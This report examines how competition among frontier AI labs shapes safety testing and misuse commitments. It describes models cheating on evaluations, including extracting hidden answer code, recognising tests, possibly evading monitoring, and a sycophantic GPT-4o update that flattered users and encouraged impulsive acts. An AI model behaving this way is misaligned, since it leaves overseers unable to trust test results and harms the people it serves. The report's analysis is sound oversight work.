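*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to show how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. It starts with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. This calculation counts only the labs' own losses, not the public's.

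Gan attributes most of the extra risk to the contest for commercial leadership, rather than to each lab's neglect of the harm it might do to the others. Removing the contest would eliminate over 90% of the difference between the 75% and 4.1% risks. This share depends heavily on his assumptions. It would be smaller if the labs' neglect of each other's losses were removed first. He also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, and set the contest's strength to produce that choice.

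These models only partly support the idea that one careful company can change an industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to being slower and safer. In Gan's calibration, rivals also slow down, but only partly, and risk across the industry falls much less than it would under a rule that bound every company.

In all these models, a disaster hurts the companies themselves, but much of the harm from AI falls on other people. Askell and colleagues gave the example of software that predicts whether defendants will commit crimes while awaiting trial. Bias in the software harms the defendants rather than the court that bought it. A company that sells such a product has less reason to be careful than the teams in the race model, who lose everything in a disaster.

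Making the company pay for all the harm would not necessarily produce the right amount of caution either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company doesn't receive all the benefits of its product. In their analysis, a company with no competitors releases a product at the right time for society only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' gains to its profit. If customers gain $2 for every dollar of profit, for example, society should bear $2 of harm for every dollar the company pays. If the company paid a larger share, it would be too slow to release useful products. Once it has a competitor, even the right share may not stop it from releasing too early.

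### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 race model, knowing more about rivals is often dangerous. Later models suggest that the danger depends on whether a small lead is enough to win and whether companies can respond to what they learn.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied countries racing to develop a dangerous military technology. They kept most of Armstrong and colleagues' model but added luck, so the side with the higher score is likely but not certain to win. When two countries learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they find they are close. Overall, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own, unless a small lead makes victory very likely. In Armstrong and colleagues'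 model, any lead makes victory certain, which helps explain why they were more worried about openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's conduct affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions while both benefit from them. AI companies are closer to this version, since several sell powerful models at the same time.

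Fudenberg and Koh find a stronger reason for openness. In their model, each firm can hold its rival to a slower pace by threatening to race if the rival does. But a firm that can hide its best model for long enough can build a big lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, the slower pace lasts only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. External assessors working inside each company could shorten that delay.

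Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace they would choose together if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, because none could get ahead of the others. Real open releases fall well short of this. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights only after it had finished the model.

Safety warnings also have a drawback, because they can reveal a company's progress to its rivals. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, it also showed OpenAI what Anthropic could now build. Sam Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded a program that gave selected cybersecurity users access to its models, but the program had been running since February, so the warning may have had little to do with the expansion. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes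 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is clearer evidence that it reacts to news of rivals' progress. OpenAI has said that it started this work within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modeled how a company's safety warning affects a rival. The warning convinces the rival that the danger is real, which is a reason to slow down, but it also suggests that the company is ahead, which can be a reason to speed up. Companies with a valuable lead have more to lose if rivals speed up, so they are more likely to keep quiet about the danger.

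In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk of an accident if a company's only reason for issuing them is to help people prevent an accident that would hurt the company too. Such a company issues a warning only when it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. Paying companies to report dangers can undo this, because they may then issue warnings that add more risk through racing than they remove.

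### The size of the prize and the cost of safety

Racing to be first makes less sense if coming second is nearly as good. Askell and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the first company to enter a market doesn't always have an advantage, and that AI development might be a race to stay ahead with no finish line. The experience of chatbot companies supports both points so far, since Google and Anthropic recovered from starting late and no product launch since 2022 has ended the race the way the first powerful AI does in the 2013 model.

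Companies may have more to gain from being first to automate AI research. Choi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a lab with better internal models develops the next generation faster, which extends its lead. If this effect is strong enough, it could effectively decide the race. A company that expects this has a reason to hurry even if it thinks losing a few weeks of sales would do it little harm.

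Competition can also make companies wait. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two companies can each release a product now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market but shows everyone whether the product is safe. Because the companies use similar technology, each can learn about its own product by watching the other's. If tests are not very informative, both may wait, each hoping the other will release first. They may also both release early just because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

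These results assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

The race model also assumes that every precaution slows a company down. Some do, as Anthropic's security work did, but rushing can also cost a company money, as Google found when it announced Bard. Buyers will often pay for accuracy and reliability, so companies have a commercial reason to work on them.

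Whether customers reward a precaution depends largely on whether they can see its effects. A business soon notices if a model gets its accounts wrong, but it is unlikely to notice whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and even if it noticed, it might not pay extra for a safer model. Competition for customers can therefore improve a model's everyday reliability while putting pressure on developers to cut back on tests for rare and catastrophic dangers. It can also penalize excessive caution, as it did with Meta's Blenderbot.

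### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can improve safety practices that customers never see. He describes a "race to the top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to attract the same people. Companies can also adopt safety techniques that rivals publish.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how competition for staff can encourage responsible practices. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept the job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

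The two-company game can show how strong this effect needs to be. If there is no penalty but a careful company attracts staff worth r from a rival that rushes, the careful company gets r instead of 0, and the rival gets 4 − r instead of 4. When r is more than 1, a company with a careful rival does best to be careful too. When r is more than 2, it does best to be careful whatever its rival does. Competition for staff can therefore have the same effect as a penalty. It can also keep a practice going after everyone has adopted it, because a company that dropped it would start losing staff.

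Competition for staff improves safety most when candidates can see a safety practice and the practice costs less than the staff are worth. Candidates can easily see a published safety policy, but not that a company quietly shortened a test from six weeks to three. Delaying a new model for a long time may also cost a company more than it could gain in recruits.

Amodei's account is plausible, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. The best publicly known candidate for a copied practice is the frontier safety framework, since the Seoul pledges came less than nine months after Anthropic published the first one. But governments were also asking for such pledges, so competition for recruits can't fully explain them. Anthropic loosened some of its commitments in 2026, partly because rivals had not matched them, which suggests that the pressure on those rivals was too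 weak to make them adopt the most demanding commitments.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring tactic and thinks its effects are usually good. But he worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits. Those companies might still adopt a good practice as a result, though perhaps not the most important one.

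His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the extra speed. The 2013 race model shows how much safety could be lost when a new competitor enters. If the newcomer halves the leader's advantage, the leader's safety also halves, unless enmity between them falls by half too. In the earlier example, e would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 just to keep the risk at 40%.

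Amodei acknowledges a tension, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does this only sometimes, and adds that a company doesn't have to lead to run a race to the top. Amodei agrees, but says the effect is weaker from behind. The case for Anthropic staying at the frontier depends a good deal on how much weaker the effect is, and neither offers evidence on this.

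## How deadlines shorten safety testing

Most safety tests need a nearly finished model, so they happen in the last weeks before a launch. If a company moves a launch forward to answer a rival, or if training runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testing is the main step left to shorten. Outsiders learn how long testing took from staff who talk to reporters, from independent testers and occasionally from the companies.

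### What the tests involve

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new models at the time. Staff ran each model through fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. Experienced employees also talked to it, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks." Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tested for the ability to help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and people inside and outside the company did red teaming, which means attacking a model to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users to see how they rated it. For big launches, the company described its safety tests in a system card.

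More computers can speed up tests with fixed questions, but other testing takes days or weeks regardless. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside testers who have one to three weeks can try basic prompts and public benchmarks, which often reveal only obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat the ones that failed, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. But the developer has to supervise longer tests, and the model may change so much in a month that the testers end up assessing something the company never releases.

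METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent two weeks testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early version on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. A two-month test would have left more time to rerun the tests.

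When time runs short, companies have the most reason to skip tests that are expensive and whose absence few outsiders would notice. One such test is fine-tuning a copy of the model on specialized data, for example in biology, to find out how dangerous it could become in expert hands. This takes custom data, computing power and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests but ran them only on older, less capable models, according to an April 2025 *Financial Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it documents its methods openly. Companies can postpone a system card even more easily, since the product works without it.

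### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Testers did not find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities until two months into OpenAI's six months of safety work on the model, a person familiar with the work told the *Financial Times*, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test of a few weeks might have missed them.

OpenAI sharply shortened at least one important set of safety tests for GPT-4o, which it launched on May 13, 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic dangers because OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the tests took one week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, according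 to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

OpenAI squeezed its tests for the worst dangers into that week, but GPT-4o also had other testing. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the model's system card, which dates the outside red teaming from early March to late June. The red teamers therefore had more than two months before the launch and continued for over a month after it.

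### What staff testimony can show

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), resigned the week GPT-4o launched. He said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety and that it had become a lower priority than "shiny products." Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it had promised for work on the most dangerous kind of AI.

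Leike's statement is good evidence about the leaders' priorities, because he was senior enough to know them and gave up an important job before making it publicly under his own name. It is weak evidence about any particular test, because he gave no dates or durations and his own team worked mainly on longer-term research. His move soon afterward to Anthropic, a competitor, is a possible reason to discount the statement, although someone with his views might well have gone there anyway.

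The anonymous sources on GPT-4o were more specific, but readers can't check what they said or how much of the work they saw. Even insiders may see little of a company's safety work. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it." Unhappy employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to reporters. But staff who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about real problems. In 2024, a group of OpenAI insiders complained of a culture of recklessness and secrecy, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Testimony is most useful when a document or the company itself confirms part of it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

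### The claim that months became days

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* cited eight people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, with fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers expected to have less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," one of them said. The sources blamed competition, and The Decoder's account names Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with.

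The report also said that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of models and then released later ones. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests.

Five days after the report, OpenAI released o3. According to its system card, METR worked on o3 and a smaller model for 15 days, though METR counted three weeks. At least one outside group therefore had more than "days," but far less than the six months spent on GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4 slightly exaggerates the drop in testing time, because OpenAI also used those six months to build safeguards.

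Short tests began before 2025. In September 2024, METR had six days to test o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. That was four months before DeepSeek released R1, a rival model. Competition may still have shortened the tests, but no single launch by a rival can explain the change.

### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and anyone could use it during the roughly three weeks before Google published its model card, the company's name for a system card. Google said that it had tested the model for safety and that, because the first release was experimental, it could publish the card at a fuller launch.

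In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when a model gets materially better, so the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, asked where they were. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, so the group suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had used a frontier model for seven days when only its predecessor's model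 card was available.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Jurinčić, whose team at the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, saw less of a difference between it and frontier models than OpenAI did. He told CyberScoop that OpenAI kept comparing GPT-4.1 with the model most of its business customers used, so he expected many of them to switch. His team needed four to five hours to write instructions that kept the new model secure, and he thought less specialized companies would reuse their old instructions.

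Without a system card, customers adopting GPT-4.1 had no way to know that it was especially vulnerable to one common kind of attack. When the model reached ChatGPT a month later, VentureBeat reported that it had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a standard set of attacks on a model's safeguards, though it resisted 96% of attacks written by people. OpenAI's card for o3 reports a score of 0.97 on StrongReject. A missing card doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests, and OpenAI clearly ran some on GPT-4.1 at some point.

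### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that proved sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

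OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including a new training reward for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. People often like to hear that they are right, so the reward probably favored agreement. Results from the fixed tests and a trial with a small number of users looked fine. None of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

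Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose not to hold it back on that basis alone and launched it because trial users liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call." It promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

OpenAI mentioned no deadline or rival in its account, so the episode is poor evidence that competition shortened the tests. Two more weeks of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. But a less hurried company might have spent a few days finding out what was bothering its testers. The episode also complicates the old Silicon Valley argument for testing products on the public. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, told Axios in 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab." In this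 case users did expose the problem within days, but a very large number of them spent a weekend with a chatbot that validated their worst impulses.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Two months earlier, Anthropic had faced a similar choice and waited. In mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, senior safety staff told Dario Amodei that without the right safeguards, the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

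According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, so they began testing the model in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. They offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei recalls answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." The team took almost a week and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little late, and Amodei called the delay "painful" given the competition.

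Most of this account comes from Amodei, who has an interest in telling it, and the article doesn't give the original release date. Still, he chose a slower test when his own staff had offered him a quick one. It helped that Anthropic already had a written policy. At the time, the policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could give significant help with biological weapons, and until they were ready Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some answers or delay its release. The staff's worry therefore raised a specific question that they could answer by testing. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was off, and there was no rule for what to do about it.

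The delay also lasted only a few days, so the case is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if the safe choice meant a delay of three months.

### How long outside testers get now

Companies seldom publish how long their own staff test a model, so the best figures on testing time are for outside testers. Miclchen collected these figures from system cards and testers' reports, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI in the table) is a government body, and SecureBio specializes in biological risks.

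| Model | Release | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | a week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
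| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing periods in the table were short at first, lengthened for a while at OpenAI and then became short again, rather than declining steadily since 2024. However, different testers do different work, and many models are missing because nobody disclosed a figure. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that a tester received as much as 20 business days, or four weeks, before release. METR spent three of those weeks on its evaluation.

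Claude Opus 4.6 had the shortest testing period. Anthropic released it within an hour of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would have given Apollo more time if OpenAI had not been about to launch.

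Outside testing is limited by access and confidentiality terms as well as time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outsiders get, and often let them only send the model questions and read its answers. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI did not use its review to change any conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such tests as formal oversight.

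In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside the companies with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could start work before a model is finished, so they would depend less on the last few days before release. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

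### Releasing a model to a few partners

A limited release, like those of Mythos and GPT-5.6, is an option between launching too early and not launching at all. The developer can vet each partner, monitor its use of the model and quickly revoke its access. If the model is good at finding security flaws, partners can also use it to fix their software before attackers get anything as powerful. The company can show investors and recruits that it has matched a rival, which may ease some of the pressure to rush a public launch.

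A limited release works best when the main danger is misuse by strangers, as it was when OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August over hacking concerns (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It is less useful for discovering unknown problems, because carefully chosen partners don't behave like criminals or lonely people. The small trial of the GPT-4o update produced only positive results because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked it. A limited release also doesn't reduce the dangers of using a model inside the company that made it.

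### Whether automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI responded to the complaints of 2025 mainly by saying that automated tests let it do the same work faster, which is partly right. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning with catching many cases of cheating and helping to show that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. People would have needed far longer to read all of that reasoning.

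METR's staff still had to check the results by hand when they used an AI monitor to look for cheating in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts at tasks. The monitor flagged 27 attempts, and the staff found that only 14 of them involved real cheating.

Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were doing so well on most of its tests of independent work that the scores were no longer very informative. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Short deadlines leave too little time to develop harder tests.

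In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number, and running the same tasks faster would not have helped. It relied instead on OpenAI's own scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

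Some models also recognize tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it didn't mention this. This makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of good behavior in real use, even if developers can run many automated tests overnight.

Automation can justify spending less time testing a small update for known dangers, but it is a weak reason to rush the testing of a model with new abilities. Companies can't always tell which kind of release they have. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch after it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it had expected to be a fairly subtle change.

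More testing time before release would not resolve every safety concern. METR worries that future models may seem better behaved only because they have learned to evade their developer's monitoring. It says testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to rule this out, so ordinary pre-release tests can't do it, however long they run.

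## What leaders admit about misuse and disinformation

Companies know about some dangers before they test a model. In the spring of 2023, just after their companies launched new products, the heads of OpenAI and Google both warned on television that people would use AI to deceive each other. They were talking about misuse, which is harm that people do with an AI system, and especially about disinformation, which is false content spread to deceive. (Researchers call a model's unintended errors hallucinations.) Over the next three years, the companies made written promises about these dangers and sometimes changed their products, though not always in ways that matched the warnings.

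### The warnings of 2023

The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told ABC News that he was "particularly worried that these models could be used for large-scale disinformation," according to Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). He also worried about cyberattacks and about other developers who would set fewer safety limits than OpenAI. But he defended the launch, arguing that developing the technology in secret and releasing it all at once would be worse. People needed time to get used to it, he said, and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes while the stakes were relatively low.

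Sundar Pichai told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April, less than four weeks after Google opened Bard to the public, that AI would make the problem of disinformation "much bigger." He said it would be easy to make a video of him or the interviewer saying something they had never said. Bard produced only text at the time, so he was describing a danger of AI in general rather than of Bard itself. When asked whether Bard was safe for society, Pichai said he thought so, because Google had launched it as a limited experiment. He added that Google was holding back more capable versions for further testing, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. Slashdot's *How Google's 'Don't Be Evil' Motto Has Evolved For the AI Age* reports that he also wanted laws with consequences for people who make harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

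In *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, Fordyce and Murray (2023) described the interview as part of a publicity drive by a normally press-shy company that was very worried about its rivals. On May 10, Google opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, had left Google by then. Fortune (2023) reported his fear that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore." He thought Google had been a careful steward of the technology until Microsoft added OpenAI's model to Bing and Google raced to respond. He told the *New York Times* that such competition could be impossible to stop, 9to5Google reported. In a post quoted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he denied leaving to criticize Google, which he said had acted very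 responsibly. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Hinton had no product to launch, so his agreement with Altman and Pichai is some evidence that the danger was real, whatever their reasons for mentioning it.

Altman was more specific when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT as an iPhone app. Senator Josh Hawley asked about models that could predict public opinion and help campaigns manipulate voters. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern, along with models that could persuade people one at a time through "interactive disinformation," and said he was nervous because of the election the following year. He expected people to adapt, as they had when Photoshop made it easy to fake a photograph, though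 he thought AI would be "like that, but on steroids." He wanted companies to tell people when they were talking to an AI, and suggested that the government might license models above some level of capability.

Hawley then asked whether companies would use AI to capture people's attention and manipulate them for profit. Altman answered that OpenAI wouldn't have a business model based on advertising and wasn't trying to get people to use ChatGPT more. He said the company would prefer that they use it less because it was short of chips. OpenAI now sells advertising. Altman's 2023 answer was not a formal commitment, but a senator who relied on it would have been wrong about the company's incentives within three years.

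OpenAI built a safeguard for the 2024 election, which Altman was nervous about. ChatGPT refused to make images of the main candidates, and the company estimated that it turned down more than 250,000 such requests in the month before election day. This rule is fairly easy to enforce because the request contains a famous name. The one-on-one persuasion that Altman described to the Senate is much harder to block because it can look like any other conversation about politics.

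### The Munich accord

In February 2024, 20 companies addressed some of these worries in a joint promise, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), which they announced at a security conference in Munich. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's social network X, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The number of signatories later grew to 27. OpenAI had unveiled Sora, its first text-to-video model, the day before the announcement.

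The companies committed to eight steps through the end of 2024. These included assessing their models for the risk of deceptive election content, trying to detect such content on their platforms, sharing what they learned with each other and telling the public what they were doing. They also agreed to work toward attaching machine-readable labels to realistic AI images, audio and video. Many of the steps begin with words such as "supporting," "seeking" or "continuing," so a company could honor them without achieving any result.

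The accord also left out much of what Altman had warned about. It defined deceptive election content as convincing audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. This definition excluded text, so it would not have covered a chatbot that spent an hour telling a voter false things about a candidate. The accord excluded research models and products sold mainly to businesses as well.

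In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on democracy, looked at how the companies followed through. About 85% gave some information on their progress to a senator who wrote to them, but fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the center's own questions. On average, the responses addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Google gave details, such as a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't say what they did about it.

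The center took the companies' claims at face value because it had no way to check them. The accord had no agreed measures of progress and did not provide for audits, so even a perfect score would have meant only that a company had described its work well. As the accord's term ended, Just Security, a law and policy publication, also criticized its lack of concrete benchmarks.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

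Unlike the Munich accord, a company's own framework can block the release of a product. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in every category and could deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) gave a medium rating for persuasion to deep research, a tool that writes reports from material it finds online. A rating one level higher would have required OpenAI to reduce the risk or hold the product back.

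OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category on April 15, 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives several reasons. OpenAI already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations among its users. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it was supporting state bills on labels that show where content comes from. Persuasion also didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI would handle persuasion partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

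Severity was one of five criteria in the new framework. A risk also had to be plausible, measurable, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion for more than a year, so it could evidently measure that risk to some extent. The definition of severity was probably the main obstacle to including persuasion. A manipulated election may be impossible to undo, but it needn't kill anyone, and nobody knows how to estimate the damage in dollars. Because OpenAI counted only casualties and financial damage, it excluded most of the harm that Altman had described to the Senate two years earlier.

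OpenAI had a reasonable argument for monitoring users. An influence operation needs fake accounts, an audience and money as well as a persuasive model, so testing the model before release reveals only part of the danger, and monitoring can reveal the rest. But monitoring starts only after the model is available, and OpenAI could have kept a test as well. It also didn't move persuasion to its new list of risks for further research. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay with" that decision. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

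It isn't clear that OpenAI's old persuasion category ever delayed a product. In a February 2025 document, OpenAI seemed to say that its work on persuasion was a reason for keeping deep research out of its API, the service through which other developers use its models. OpenAI then said that the wording was wrong and the two were unrelated, according to TechCrunch. No public evidence shows that competition led OpenAI to drop the category. That explanation would be much more likely if internal test results showed that the next few models were about to be rated high in it.

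In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new danger threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. When a model reaches such a threshold, Google reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. Competition evidently doesn't force every company to drop a risk category because one rival has.

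But Google's model was less safe than a comparison of the companies' frameworks would suggest. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the testers didn't need any tricks to get around its safeguards. This doesn't necessarily mean Google broke its framework, because the test measured willingness rather than success, and Google's threshold is about unusually powerful manipulation.

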